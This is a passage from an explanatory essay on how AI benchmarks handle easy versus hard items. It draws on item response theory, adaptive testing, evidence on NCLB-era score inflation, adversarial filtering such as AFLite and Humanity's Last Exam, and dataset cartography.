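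A high value indicates an odd pattern but not its cause. The person may have been careless or copied the hard answers, or the answer key may be wrong. The check also depends on how difficulty was estimated. If researchers estimate it only from AI models' answers, and every model tends to misread neon signs, a question about a neon sign counts as hard and no model's pattern looks odd. Estimating difficulty from people's answers would expose the problem.

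Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, dealt with such errors more directly, by putting a ceiling on the curve. In their four-parameter model,

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)),

where c is the chance that someone of very low ability guesses correctly, and d is the highest chance that anyone can reach. If d is 0.97, a test-taker of unlimited ability still has a 3% chance of error. The quantity 1 − d is thus a residual error rate, and the one- and two-parameter models assume that it is zero.

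That assumption affects how researchers interpret a mistake. Under the one-parameter model, an AI system whose ability is eight units above an item's difficulty should miss the item about once in 3,000 tries. If the system misses it 3% of the time, the model can fit that rate only by placing the item about 3.5 units below the system's ability, as if the item were still slightly hard for it. The errors could instead reflect a ceiling on accuracy, in which case they should level off as systems get stronger rather than keep falling.

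The ceiling made little difference to how students were scored. Barton and Lord used four data sets to compare their model with the three-parameter one, which allows for guessing but has no ceiling. The extra parameter improved the fit in only two of them, and the students' ability estimates generally stayed the same. Students may still have slipped, since an ability estimate can be accurate despite a few slips, but test makers who only wanted ability estimates had little reason to include the ceiling.

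The ceiling is also hard to estimate. Linacre, in *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes = No*, warns that estimates of these limits may be poor where data are sparse. An exam for people may have few candidates whose ability is far above an easy item, and each normally answers it once. *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes* describes the ceiling as "carelessness" specific to an item. To find out whether one AI model slips more often than another, researchers would need a ceiling for each AI model, which the standard statistical model lacks.

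### Item response theory in AI benchmarks

Researchers in language processing have used these methods for about a decade. In 2016, John Lalor and colleagues used answers from a large group of people to estimate how hard each item was for humans, then placed a language system on the resulting scale. Later work mostly used answers from AI systems instead. In 2021, Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues used this approach to argue that leaderboards should account for how informative each item is. That year, Clara Vania and colleagues compared 29 test sets by how well they could distinguish between strong models. One of the best was HellaSwag, in which a system picks the most likely continuation of a short description.

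HellaSwag has since become much less useful for that purpose. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) followed the open model OLMo2-7B through its training. During the last 30% of the run, its accuracy on 500 HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, even though the model was still improving.

Hofmann and colleagues' method, Fluid Benchmarking, borrows computerised adaptive testing from education. They first fitted a two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks, using the answers of 102 language models. When testing a new language model, the program updates its estimate of that model's ability after each answer, then chooses the unused item that gives the most information at that estimate. The next item is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. The test ends after a set number of items.

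The researchers tested Fluid Benchmarking on six language models, each at 61 to 94 checkpoints during training. One test measured how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten items, Fluid Benchmarking was off by 10.1 places on average, while plain accuracy on ten random items was off by 20.0. With 500 items, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places, so most of the advantage was gone. Fluid Benchmarking also reduced the noise between one checkpoint and the next, by about half with 500 items, and most of that reduction came from the choice of items. On HellaSwag, the estimated ability of OLMo2-7B rose steadily to the end of its training.

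*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same kind of adaptive testing to the safety of AI models.

### Whether adaptive tests still ask easy questions

Adaptive selection also stops testing easy items, separately for each model, as that model improves. When Hofmann and colleagues tested the open model OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag, the program chose very easy items early in training and gradually harder ones later. Once a strong model's ability estimate has settled, the program chooses an item the model has a 97% chance of answering correctly only after it has used up the equally discriminating items nearer 50%.

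The hypothetical developer is choosing between change A, which helps only on easy items, and change B, which helps on hard items but slightly hurts performance on easy ones. An adaptive test would draw nearly all its questions from the hard items, because the model answers those correctly close to 50% of the time. It would therefore show a clear improvement from B and no change from A.

This would be harmless if success on hard items guaranteed success on easy ones. That is often a reasonable assumption for children learning arithmetic, since a child who can do long division can nearly always subtract. It is less safe for AI models, which can fail simple questions while doing very well in mathematics. An adaptive test would still detect a collapse on easy items, because a model that fails its opening items gets easier ones next, but it would miss a fall from 97% to 96%. A tester could give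 every model a fixed block of easy items outside the adaptive part and report that score separately, but the block would have to be large to detect a one-point fall.

The selection rule also tends to screen out faulty questions. Because information grows with the square of discrimination, the program avoids items that strong models miss about as often as weak ones, and many of those have wrong answer keys. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions per 100-item adaptive test, compared with 0.75 in 100 items chosen at random. But the program would also tend to avoid a sound, simple question on which even strong models make random mistakes, because its discrimination would be low too. Someone has to read the question and check the key to tell the two cases apart.

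Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping the test early, once the standard error of the ability estimate was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. That took about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. The rule suits a ranking test, because the test ends when the tester knows enough to place the model. A test that certifies a model on an essential easy task would have to continue until the tester could rule out an unacceptable error rate. About 300 correct answers in a row are enough to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

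Certification seems the more suitable aim for many safety tests. An adaptive test will mostly skip prompts that a model almost always handles safely, because they provide the least information about its ability. But even a rare failure on some of these prompts might do serious harm.

### What carries over to AI

Benchmark makers can use much of the blueprint method with little change. They can write down a purpose, collect a sample of what users ask, and rate each kind of request by how often it comes up and how much harm a wrong answer would do. These ratings then determine each kind's share of the test, regardless of how easy it is. Benchmark makers would need to repeat the survey far more often than every seven to ten years. Even in medicine, a single change can force an early review, as when new guidelines on hormone replacement therapy in the early 2000s led USMLE to re-examine its questions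 on the subject.

Unlike a person, an AI model in a fresh conversation normally doesn't remember earlier questions, so testers can ask it the same one again. This lets them measure the residual error rate directly, while Barton and Lord had to infer it from the shape of a curve. If a model fails 3% of the time, a thousand independent answers will estimate that rate with a standard error of about half a percentage point. Rerunning also eases the Academy's worry about extra conditions. When a model misses an essential item, the tester can ask it several hundred more times to find out whether the model fails on 1% of attempts or 30%.

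Few benchmark studies collect that many answers. Sun and colleagues ran up to 32 attempts per item, but a model with a 3% error rate on an item still has a 38% chance of answering it correctly all 32 times. With fewer attempts, easy items are even harder to tell apart. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that every item that none of their 102 models solved gets the same maximum difficulty. Items that every model solved likewise get the same difficulty, even though one might have a true failure rate of 1% and another practically zero.

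The small number of AI models is also a problem. Hundreds of thousands of people take licensing and certification exams each year, as Margolis and colleagues note, and most have no connection to one another. Many AI models share training data or descend from the same base model, so 102 of them provide less evidence than 102 unrelated people would. Hofmann and colleagues excluded models related to the six they were testing. They also found that fitting one difficulty scale to all six benchmarks gave worse results than fitting a separate scale to each. This makes a common scale less promising as a way to find out which benchmarks lack easy items, but doesn't rule it out.

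The hardest difference to manage is that developers can train their models against the test. Exam boards guard against similar preparation by keeping their questions secret. Margolis and colleagues describe a case in which a proctor caught an employee of an exam-preparation company trying to leave an American bar exam with test content on scratch paper. The investigation uncovered about 100 stolen questions, and the exam's owner sued the company. A public benchmark's questions are on the web, where an AI developer can collect them along with other training data. The questions then become easier for the next model even if its general ability hasn't changed.

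A benchmark maker can publish the percentages and keep the live questions private, as USMLE does. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for models to memorise answers, but the difficulty mix still affects developers' incentives. A developer who knows that a secret test contains only hard questions can still aim training at hard questions.

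## How school teaching responded to what tests measured

For years, American schools knew how state tests would be scored and could partly predict what would be on them. The No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB), a federal law signed in January 2002, required every state to test reading and mathematics each year in grades 3 to 8 and at least once in high school. States then rated each school on its progress towards "proficiency" goals. Schools that received federal aid for disadvantaged students faced growing penalties if they kept falling short, from having to let students transfer elsewhere to having to replace the staff. In the multitask model, effort moves towards whatever is rewarded, and researchers could use the scores from these years to check whether this happened in schools.

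### Pass rates and the students near the line

Many of these systems rated a school by how many students scored above a fixed mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and each student's score varies by chance around their own average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A teacher has time to give one student extra help, which will raise their average by 5 points.

| Student's average score | Chance of passing without help | Chance of passing with help |
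|---|---|---|
| 40 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2% | 16% |
| 57 | 27% | 66% |
| 62 | 66% | 92% |
| 75 | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

In a class of 25, the help raises the mean score by 0.2 points whoever gets it, so a teacher judged on the mean has no reason to favour any of these students. A teacher judged on the pass rate should help the student at 57 and can safely neglect the one at 75, who would still have about a 98% chance of passing after slipping to 70.

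Teachers in Chicago seem to have responded in roughly this way. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied two reforms in the city's public schools: a district programme that began in 1996 and the arrival of NCLB in 2002. For the second, they compared fifth graders who took the state test in 2002, when it counted under the new law, with fifth graders who had similar third-grade scores but took it in 2001. After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among students in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. Dee and Jacob (2010), who reviewed the evidence in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, report that the weakest students' scores stayed the same or fell after NCLB. The evidence for the strongest students was mixed.

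Chicago's proficiency requirements were stricter in some grades and years than in others, so Neal and Schanzenbach could check whether students in the middle simply respond best to any reform. Their results suggest that when the requirement changed, teachers shifted their attention to the students near the new one, which is hard to explain without the pass mark.

Easy benchmark items are like students who are almost certain to pass, while the neglected weak students, who had no hope of passing, are like items far beyond a model's ability. John Krieg's study of Washington state is therefore more relevant to easy items than the Chicago results for weak students. Dee and Jacob report that Krieg found students at both ends of the range did worse when their school faced possible penalties under NCLB.

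AI benchmarks usually report a mean over items that a model gets either right or wrong, so the score is a pass rate for items. The same gain in ability raises the score most on items that the model gets right about half the time, much as extra help raises a school's pass rate most when it goes to students near the passing mark.

### Topics that tests leave out

Teachers can also choose between topics. American states publish standards, which state what students should know or be able to do in each grade, and a test has room for only some of them. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) analysed individual items from three states' mathematics and reading tests. The tests emphasised some standards year after year and consistently left others out, and a few standards typically accounted for a substantial fraction of the points. Students did better on items testing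 standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests.

The likely explanation is that teachers had noticed which standards kept coming up. The comparison can't prove this, because states may often test a standard because later work depends on it, and teachers would spend time on it anyway for the same reason. Frequently tested standards may also be easier to learn. Still, of the school studies, this one is closest to the situation of an AI developer looking at a benchmark, because the kinds of items differ in how much of the test they take up.

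A test blueprint doesn't remove the incentive, because if test makers choose the same content every year, teachers can learn which standards are safe to skip. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, Koretz (2005) similarly argues that there are good reasons to match tests to the standards, but that doing so isn't enough to prevent inflated scores.

Suppose a state has 20 equally important standards and tests the same ten every year. Students start with 60% mastery of all 20. Teachers then move time to the ten tested standards, where mastery rises to 80%, while mastery of the other ten falls to 50%. Every question on the test matches a standard, and the score rises by 20 points, but average mastery of all 20 standards rises by only five points. If mastery of the untested standards had fallen to 40%, the score would have risen just as much, but average mastery would not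 have changed.

Dee and Jacob found evidence that NCLB also led teachers to move time from social studies and science to the tested subjects, particularly reading.

### Gains that don't carry over to another test

Researchers usually look for this problem by giving students a second test that nobody has prepared them for. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) defines score inflation as gains on high-stakes exams that outpace those on low-stakes exams. The usual low-stakes test in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of students in each state. It doesn't affect students' grades or schools' ratings, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it.

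A 1991 study by Koretz and colleagues examined a large school district that had replaced its third-grade mathematics test with a competing one. Average scores dropped by about half a school year, then climbed back over the next four years as the new test became familiar. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of current students, who scored about half a school year lower on it than students had when the district still used it.

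That result is directly relevant to what happens when AI developers move on from a benchmark. After the district stopped using a test, performance on it fell, even though scores on its replacement were rising. However, the old scores may have been inflated too, in which case students had lost some familiarity with that test's questions but little knowledge of mathematics. The new test also wasn't designed to be harder, so we can't infer from the drop what effect a change in difficulty has.

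Later comparisons with NAEP covered whole states. Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether Kentucky's large gains on its state test reflected real learning in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*. In mathematics, those gains were roughly four times as large as the state's gains on NAEP. RAND researchers studied Texas in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* after noticing an unusual relationship between state scores and results from tests the researchers had given in a few schools. They too found much larger gains on the state test than on NAEP. Jacob found considerable score inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems.

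The average gap between gains on state tests and gains on NAEP is smaller in recent data. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that state test scores improved more than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years between 2009 and 2024. Two earlier studies had put the gap at 0.08. The 2026 paper used 628 pairs of two-year trends, each pair covering the same state, grade and subject, and left out periods in which a state had changed its test or its scoring. A difference of 0.05 would move a typical student past only about 2% of the others, but it would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation if it continued for ten years on an unchanged test. State test scores rose by an average of 0.046 per two-year period while NAEP scores fell slightly, by 0.005, so the choice of test also affects whether students appear to have improved over these years.

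Some of that gap may reflect real progress rather than inflation. State tests cover what the state asked schools to teach, while NAEP covers a national framework, so students could improve on state material that NAEP mostly doesn't test. Reardon and colleagues describe the gap without trying to divide it between the two explanations. The distinction matters less to a benchmark user than to someone judging schools, because either way a gain on the chosen test overstates the gain on the other one.

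Some critics doubt that high stakes are to blame for score inflation. The essay *Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the 1991 study named neither the district nor the tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to check. It also argues that if stakes cause inflation, there should be more of it in grades close to a high-stakes exam and in states with higher stakes. If stakes were the only cause, inflation should have no link to other factors, such as lax security or cheating by educators. That is a fair test of whether stakes alone cause inflation, but most of the research needs only the weaker claim that stakes contribute to it. High stakes could, for example, give people a reason to cheat where lax security lets them.

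### Gains that do carry over

Accountability also seems to have helped some children learn more mathematics. About 30 states had adopted systems much like NCLB in the decade before the law, so it changed less for them than for the rest. Dee and Jacob compared the two groups' NAEP scores before and after 2002, adjusting for the early adopters' faster improvement before the law. Fourth-grade mathematics scores rose more in the states that were new to accountability. By 2007 the effect was about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 59th percentile. The trends for eighth-grade mathematics were similar but weaker, and the study found no sign of an effect on reading.

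Other studies with low-stakes tests mostly found smaller gains, and not always in the same subjects. Dee and Jacob describe work by Dale Ballou and Matthew Springer, who used a low-stakes exam in seven states to compare grades that counted towards a school's rating in a given year with grades that didn't. Mathematics scores rose modestly in the grades that counted, particularly among weaker students. Randall Reback and colleagues studied schools close to the line between meeting and missing their targets, and found gains of up to 0.07 standard deviations in reading and science but no clear gain in mathematics. An earlier study by Jacob found that scores on Chicago's high-stakes test rose after the city's 1990s reform, but younger students made no similar gains on a low-stakes state exam.

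These gains are compatible with score inflation. If scores rise by 0.4 on a state's own test and by 0.2 on NAEP, students have learned something, but less than the state test suggests. The national results are harder to reconcile with those from Chicago, because Dee and Jacob found similar gains in mathematics for weak, average and strong students and no sign of harm at either end. This may be partly because each state set its own proficiency mark. If teachers in one state concentrated on fairly weak students and teachers in another on fairly strong ones, the gains could look even in the national average. Chicago's results also come from high-stakes exams, so some of the gain in the middle may reflect test preparation that wouldn't raise NAEP scores.

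### From teachers to developers

The school evidence makes it quite likely that AI developers who care about a score will respond to what the test contains and how it is marked. It is weaker evidence of how strongly they will respond, because schools couldn't refuse the penalties that NCLB threatened, while AI companies choose which benchmarks to report. That choice could weaken the pressure from any single test, or it could let companies favour the tests on which their latest work looks good.

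Teaching and AI training involve different trade-offs between skills. If a teacher spends an extra hour on reading, the class has one less hour for other subjects, such as science. A single training run can improve thousands of skills at once, and a large model may have room for both easy and hard ones. But training on one skill can also directly damage another, which has no close equivalent in a school timetable.

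Schools also have a long-running test of basic skills, which AI mostly lacks. The Long-Term Trend version of NAEP has kept its content as constant as possible since the early 1970s and concentrates on material that many educators now consider basic. If a state made its own exam much harder, this test could still detect a decline in basic skills. Dee and Jacob interpret its national trends as suggesting that any benefit from NCLB was limited to certain groups, though national trends have too many possible causes to be strong evidence of the law's effect.

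None of these studies tested whether a harder exam makes students less reliable on easy material. The Chicago comparison of stricter and looser requirements comes closest, but it concerns which students got attention, and a student who gets less attention may still do simple sums correctly every time. School data is also poorly suited to the question, because each student normally answers an item only once.

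## What filtering for hard items does to a test set

Many AI benchmarks get their difficulty from filtering rather than from a planned mix of easy and hard items. A test maker collects candidate items, runs one or more existing models (the filter models) on them, keeps the items those models get wrong, and repeats this with new items or stronger models until the test is hard enough. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) acknowledge that this method is appealing because it guarantees, at least for a while, items that challenge current systems. But it doesn't require the test maker to decide how many easy items to include, and the number usually ends up close to zero.

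The filtering rule matters greatly for items that models usually get right. Suppose several models each answer an item correctly 97% of the time, independently. If the rule requires four models to all fail on one attempt each, the item survives about once in 1.2 million times (0.03⁴). Humanity's First Exam required only one failure in 20 attempts (five models with four tries each), a filter the same item would survive 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). Both rules select for difficulty, but the first removes nearly every item on which models are merely inconsistent.

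### AFLite and writing against a model

Rowan Zellers and colleagues built two early filtered tests of common sense, SWAG in 2018 and HellaSwag in 2019. A year later Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced a filtering algorithm called AFLite. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, describe how it works:

1. A researcher trains the filter model briefly on a separate part of the data, then uses it to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers.
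2. The algorithm splits the items at random, trains a simple classifier on the numbers from one part and predicts the answers for the other part. It does this many times with new splits.
3. Each item gets a predictability score, which is the share of those predictions that were correct.
4. The algorithm removes the most predictable items, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
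5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on what is left, and stops when a round removes too few items or the set has shrunk to its target size.

Phang and colleagues adapted this for test sets. Their version trains the classifiers only on training items, applies the same threshold to the test items and doesn't limit how many of them it removes per round. With most filter models, the first round removed more than half of the test items.

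The other early method used human writers. For ANLI, a 2020 test of whether one sentence follows from another, paid writers composed items, saw immediately whether a model had answered correctly, and had an incentive to make it fail. The work ran for three rounds, and before each one the researchers retrained the model on the data collected so far. They used BERT-Large in the first round and the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the other two. AdversarialQA used a similar method for reading comprehension. This kind of filter also affects what people write, because a writer who learns that the model handles one sort of question will try another.

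### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best-known later case, combined expert writers with a filter of several models. Contributors had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it, and questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, which gave contributors a good reason to keep trying.

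The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models got about 13,000 questions wrong, and these went on to expert reviewers. The public exam has 2,500 questions. Some attempts may have been edited versions of the same question, so we can't infer what share of distinct questions the models solved.

At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, although both had been used to filter out questions that models could answer. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to chance variation between attempts. They kept the questions that models sometimes answer correctly, and they warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

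Newer models do far better. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 55.5%. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge.

Filtering makes a test hard only for the models available at the time, so some of its items become easy as models improve. This has happened to HellaSwag. In principle, an old filtered test could therefore be used to check how reliably models answer easy items. However, those items would be ones that earlier models failed, and few of those from Humanity's Last Exam would be easy for people. Test makers also tend to drop a test at about the time it could start to be used this way.

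### Skills that drop out

Bowman and Dahl object mainly that filtering can remove every item that tests a skill the task requires but the filter model already has. Suppose a reading test covers negation, pronouns and dates, and the filter model is bad only at dates. Nearly all the remaining items will be about dates, so a later model that had become worse at negation would score almost as well as before. Bowman and Dahl think a valid test should cover the full range of language and skills that the task involves, and filtering makes the items less varied. They argue from how the procedure works and don't measure how many skills any real test has lost.

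The problem is clearest when a developer filters with an earlier version of its own model. Suppose version 1 solves 9,000 items in a pool of 10,000, and the developer makes a test from the 1,000 it fails. Version 2 solves 200 of those but now fails 300 of the 9,000. Accuracy on the whole pool has fallen from 90% to 89%, while the score on the filtered test has risen from 0% to 20%. The test can't register a regression, because a model can only lose items that it used to solve, and the filter removed all of them. (In practice a few would survive because version 1 happened to slip on the day.)

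Filtering also seems to remove items that are easy for people. In two of the tests that Phang and colleagues filtered, five people had labelled each item. The five mostly agreed on the items that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model did the filtering. Agreement isn't quite the same as easiness, but an item is usually clear if nearly everyone gives the same answer.

### Whose mistakes the test collects

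A filtered test consists of items that particular models got wrong, so it can be unfair to similar models. Suppose an old model fails 100 items in a pool of 1,000, and those 100 become the test. An improved version fixes half of those errors and makes no new ones, so it scores 95% on the pool and 50% on the test. An unrelated model fails 200 items at random, so it scores 80% on the pool and about 80% on the test, which puts it about 30 points ahead of the better model. The effect is probably smaller in practice because some items are hard for all models, so their errors overlap.

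Phang and colleagues used 18 language models and four tests to measure the effect of filtering. In MNLI and SNLI, a model must identify how the meanings of two sentences are related, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers filtered each test with each of the 18 models, then ran all 18 on every filtered version. They trained the models being tested separately from the copies used for filtering, and averaged the results over several runs.

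Stronger filter models produced harder tests for nearly every model tested. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed with the filter model. A model built from the same pretrained model as the filter typically ranked several places lower than on the full set. None of these models rose, and the only exceptions to the larger drops were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

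Some of the reshuffling is probably noise. After filtering with strong models, all the scores on MNLI and SNLI were between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could move a model several places in the ranking. On the two common-sense tests, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher. But noise should move models up as often as down, so it doesn't explain why models consistently did so badly on tests filtered with related models. ANLI may show the same effect, since RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds that people had written to fool it, while most other models scored at about chance.

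These models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each filter used only one of them. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several different filter models might help. Humanity's Last Exam did this, and its launch scores show no obvious penalty for the filter models. Grok 2, which was not a filter model, scored 3.0%, between two that were, GPT-4o (2.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1%). However, a modest penalty would be hard to see in scores this low.

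### Why faulty items pile up

A model usually "fails" an item whose answer key is wrong, however able it is, because the tester marks its correct answer as an error. A filter that keeps failures therefore keeps nearly all the faulty items and throws away most of the sound ones. If a fraction e of the pool is faulty, the model fails all of those, and it solves a fraction a of the sound items, then

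faulty share of the failures = e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − a)].

Suppose 2% of a pool of 1,000 items have wrong answer keys, and the filter keeps only the items a model gets wrong. If the model solves 90% of the sound items, the filtered test contains 98 sound items and the 20 faulty ones, so about 17% of it is faulty. This share grows as the filter model improves.

| Sound items the filter model solves | Faulty share of the filtered test, if 2% of the pool is faulty |
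|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 97% | 40% |
| 99% | 67% |

The last two rows show why it is so hard to build a reliability test by collecting a strong model's rare failures on easy questions. Without careful checking, a large share of those apparent failures would be the test maker's mistakes.

Real data fit this pattern. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,250 items from 18 tests of image understanding. All 12 models tested missed 695 of these items, and human checkers found that 27.8% of those were defective. Some had wrong answer keys, and others were ambiguous or had a scoring rule that could reject a correct answer written in a different form.

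A later step in the same project had a similar result. Yuan and colleagues removed the items that models could answer without seeing the image and those that nearly all models solved, which left 8,831. They confirmed faults in 1,569 of these, or 18%. They didn't check the discarded items in the same way, so the exact rate for the whole pool is unknown, but wrong keys are unlikely to be common among items where nearly every model's answer matches the key.

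Humanity's Last Exam had an additional weakness, because its reviewers didn't have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later used a public bug bounty and audits to remove errors. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, they estimate about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count. They consider this much disagreement normal for questions at this level, some of which draw on contributors' unpublished lab experience.

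In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions and accepted 668 unchanged. They revised 1,143, in some cases only to repair the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. They could not settle the other 689, often because the question left out an assumption or the experts disagreed.

The revisions raised the scores of seven leading models by 8 to 12 percentage points on the text-only questions. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points, from 8–20% to 43–52%. Dividing the first gain by the second suggests that the team made such changes to about a quarter of the text-only questions.

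Part of the gain may come from the method, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find suspect questions. They were more likely to notice a wrong answer key when the models disagreed with it, so the corrected keys may favour the models a little. But human experts made the final decisions, and gains this large are hard to explain without many real errors in the original. The faulty questions had lowered all seven models' scores but had little effect on their ranking, which stayed the same after the corrections apart from one broken tie.

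This could happen even if the contributors were careful. About 13,000 questions from 70,000 attempts passed the filter. If every faulty question passed and the later review removed faulty and sound questions at the same rate, a fault rate of about 5% among the attempts would be enough to make a quarter of the exam faulty.

### The case for filtering

Some easy items are worth removing because models can solve them without the skill the test is meant to measure. Yuan and colleagues gave five models the questions from their 18 image tests without the images. On AI2D, a test about diagrams, the models still got 66.7% right. Even consistently correct answers to questions that don't require the diagram are poor evidence that a model can read diagrams reliably.

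Hard items also make small differences between models easier to detect. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%, but Bowman and Dahl note that detecting the first improvement takes about a hundred times as many items. They dislike adversarial filtering but still want tests that are much harder, much larger or both.

MMGist shows that a test maker can remove most of the items in a pool while barely changing how it ranks models. The final version has 7,262 items, 31% of the original pool, and ranks 27 models almost exactly as the full pool does, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Yuan and colleagues also report that it separates models 78% better. They measure separation as the spread of the scores divided by the average score. The average fell from about 62% to 42%, which raises the ratio even if the spread stays the same. The spread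 itself grew by about 20%, which is a real improvement for a test of this size but much smaller than 78%.

The ranking probably survived because the filter was gentler than AFLite. Yuan and colleagues dropped an item as solved only if 12 models, from lightweight to leading ones, averaged above 90% on it. Removing such items changes the ranking very little, and no single model's mistakes determined which items stayed. The threshold is still loose for measuring consistency, because it removes items that the models get wrong one time in twelve, along with any evidence of those errors.

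Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, went further and searched the web for difficult material. For machine translation, a language model proposed about 3,000 topics. A program then repeatedly picked a topic, drew short texts on it and had three systems translate them. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the translations. While untried topics remained, the program picked one about 70% of the time and otherwise returned to the topic with the worst grades so far. It found topics nearly as hard as the hardest in the whole set at about 6% of the cost of testing everything. The hardest topic, which few people would have guessed, was the difference between a prison and a jail.

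The researchers then compared the difficult texts with randomly chosen ones. The difficult texts produced larger gaps between neighbouring systems, and rankings based on them were closer to the full set's ranking. This is a good argument for using hard items to rank translation systems on a small budget.

The same study shows that searching for hard items can also find faults in the grading. When the program searched using only scores from MetricX, an automatic measure of translation quality, the difficulty of its chosen topics by that measure rose from 17.3 to 20.1 during the search. Their difficulty by the other grader's scores fell slightly, from 6.5 to 5.7. The program was finding texts that MetricX scored harshly. Averaging the two graders' scores largely avoided this problem.

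### What a developer could gain

Bowman and Dahl worry that filtered tests reward researchers for building models that are "different without being better". A model could top the leaderboard either by making fewer errors than the filter model or just by making different ones, because the filter has removed the items on which those different errors would show. A team could even deliberately avoid the filter model's training data so that its model shares fewer of the filter model's mistakes.

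Phang and colleagues' results make it plausible that such a strategy would work, at least on a test filtered with one model. The researchers in these studies didn't examine whether any developer had tried it, or had put less work into easy inputs because a filtered test left them out. They changed the test sets and rescored existing models, so their results show that filtering changes what a score measures and, in some cases, which model ranks first.

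## Dataset cartography and training on selected examples

Researchers can filter training sets as well as test sets by difficulty, then check whether a model trained on the hard examples gets better or worse at easy ones.

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used way of sorting a dataset's examples. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) uses it to prompt language models to write training examples of a chosen difficulty.

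### Confidence and variability

The method starts by training a model on a whole dataset for several epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch, the researchers record the probability that the model gives to each example's correct label. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_E over E epochs, the example's confidence is their mean,

μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E,

and its variability is their standard deviation,

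σ = √{[(p₁ − μ)² + (p₂ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E}.

Here are three invented examples over five epochs.

| Probability of the correct label, epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy-to-learn |
| 0.30, 0.80, 0.20, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.27 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Hard-to-learn |

Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, hard-to-learn ones have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous ones have high variability. In the four datasets that Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped, most examples were easy to learn.

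The word "ambiguous" can be misleading. An example whose probabilities rise through 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 has a variability of 0.33, higher than that of the wavering example in the table, but it may be clear and the model may just have learned it late. The map is also a poor way to look for regression, because it ignores the order of the epochs. An example that the model learns and one that it forgets can have the same confidence and variability. *SOI Matters* (2025), which defines confidence slightly differently, found forgotten examples in all three regions, though more of them in the ambiguous one.

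"Easy" here also means easy for one model. Swayamdipta and colleagues point out that an example may change region when the map is made with a different model. However, they found that people mostly agreed on the labels of high-confidence examples. Agreement between people is a less dependable sign that an example is easy for a model. In *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), only 24% of the examples that people agreed on were in the easy-to-learn region, though that share depends on where one draws the region's border.

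### Training on a third of the data

The main experiment used WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which each item is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. For example, someone buys roses instead of carnations because one was more beautiful, and the model has to choose which. Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped about 40,000 training examples with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. They then used different methods to select several subsets, each a third of the examples, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset.

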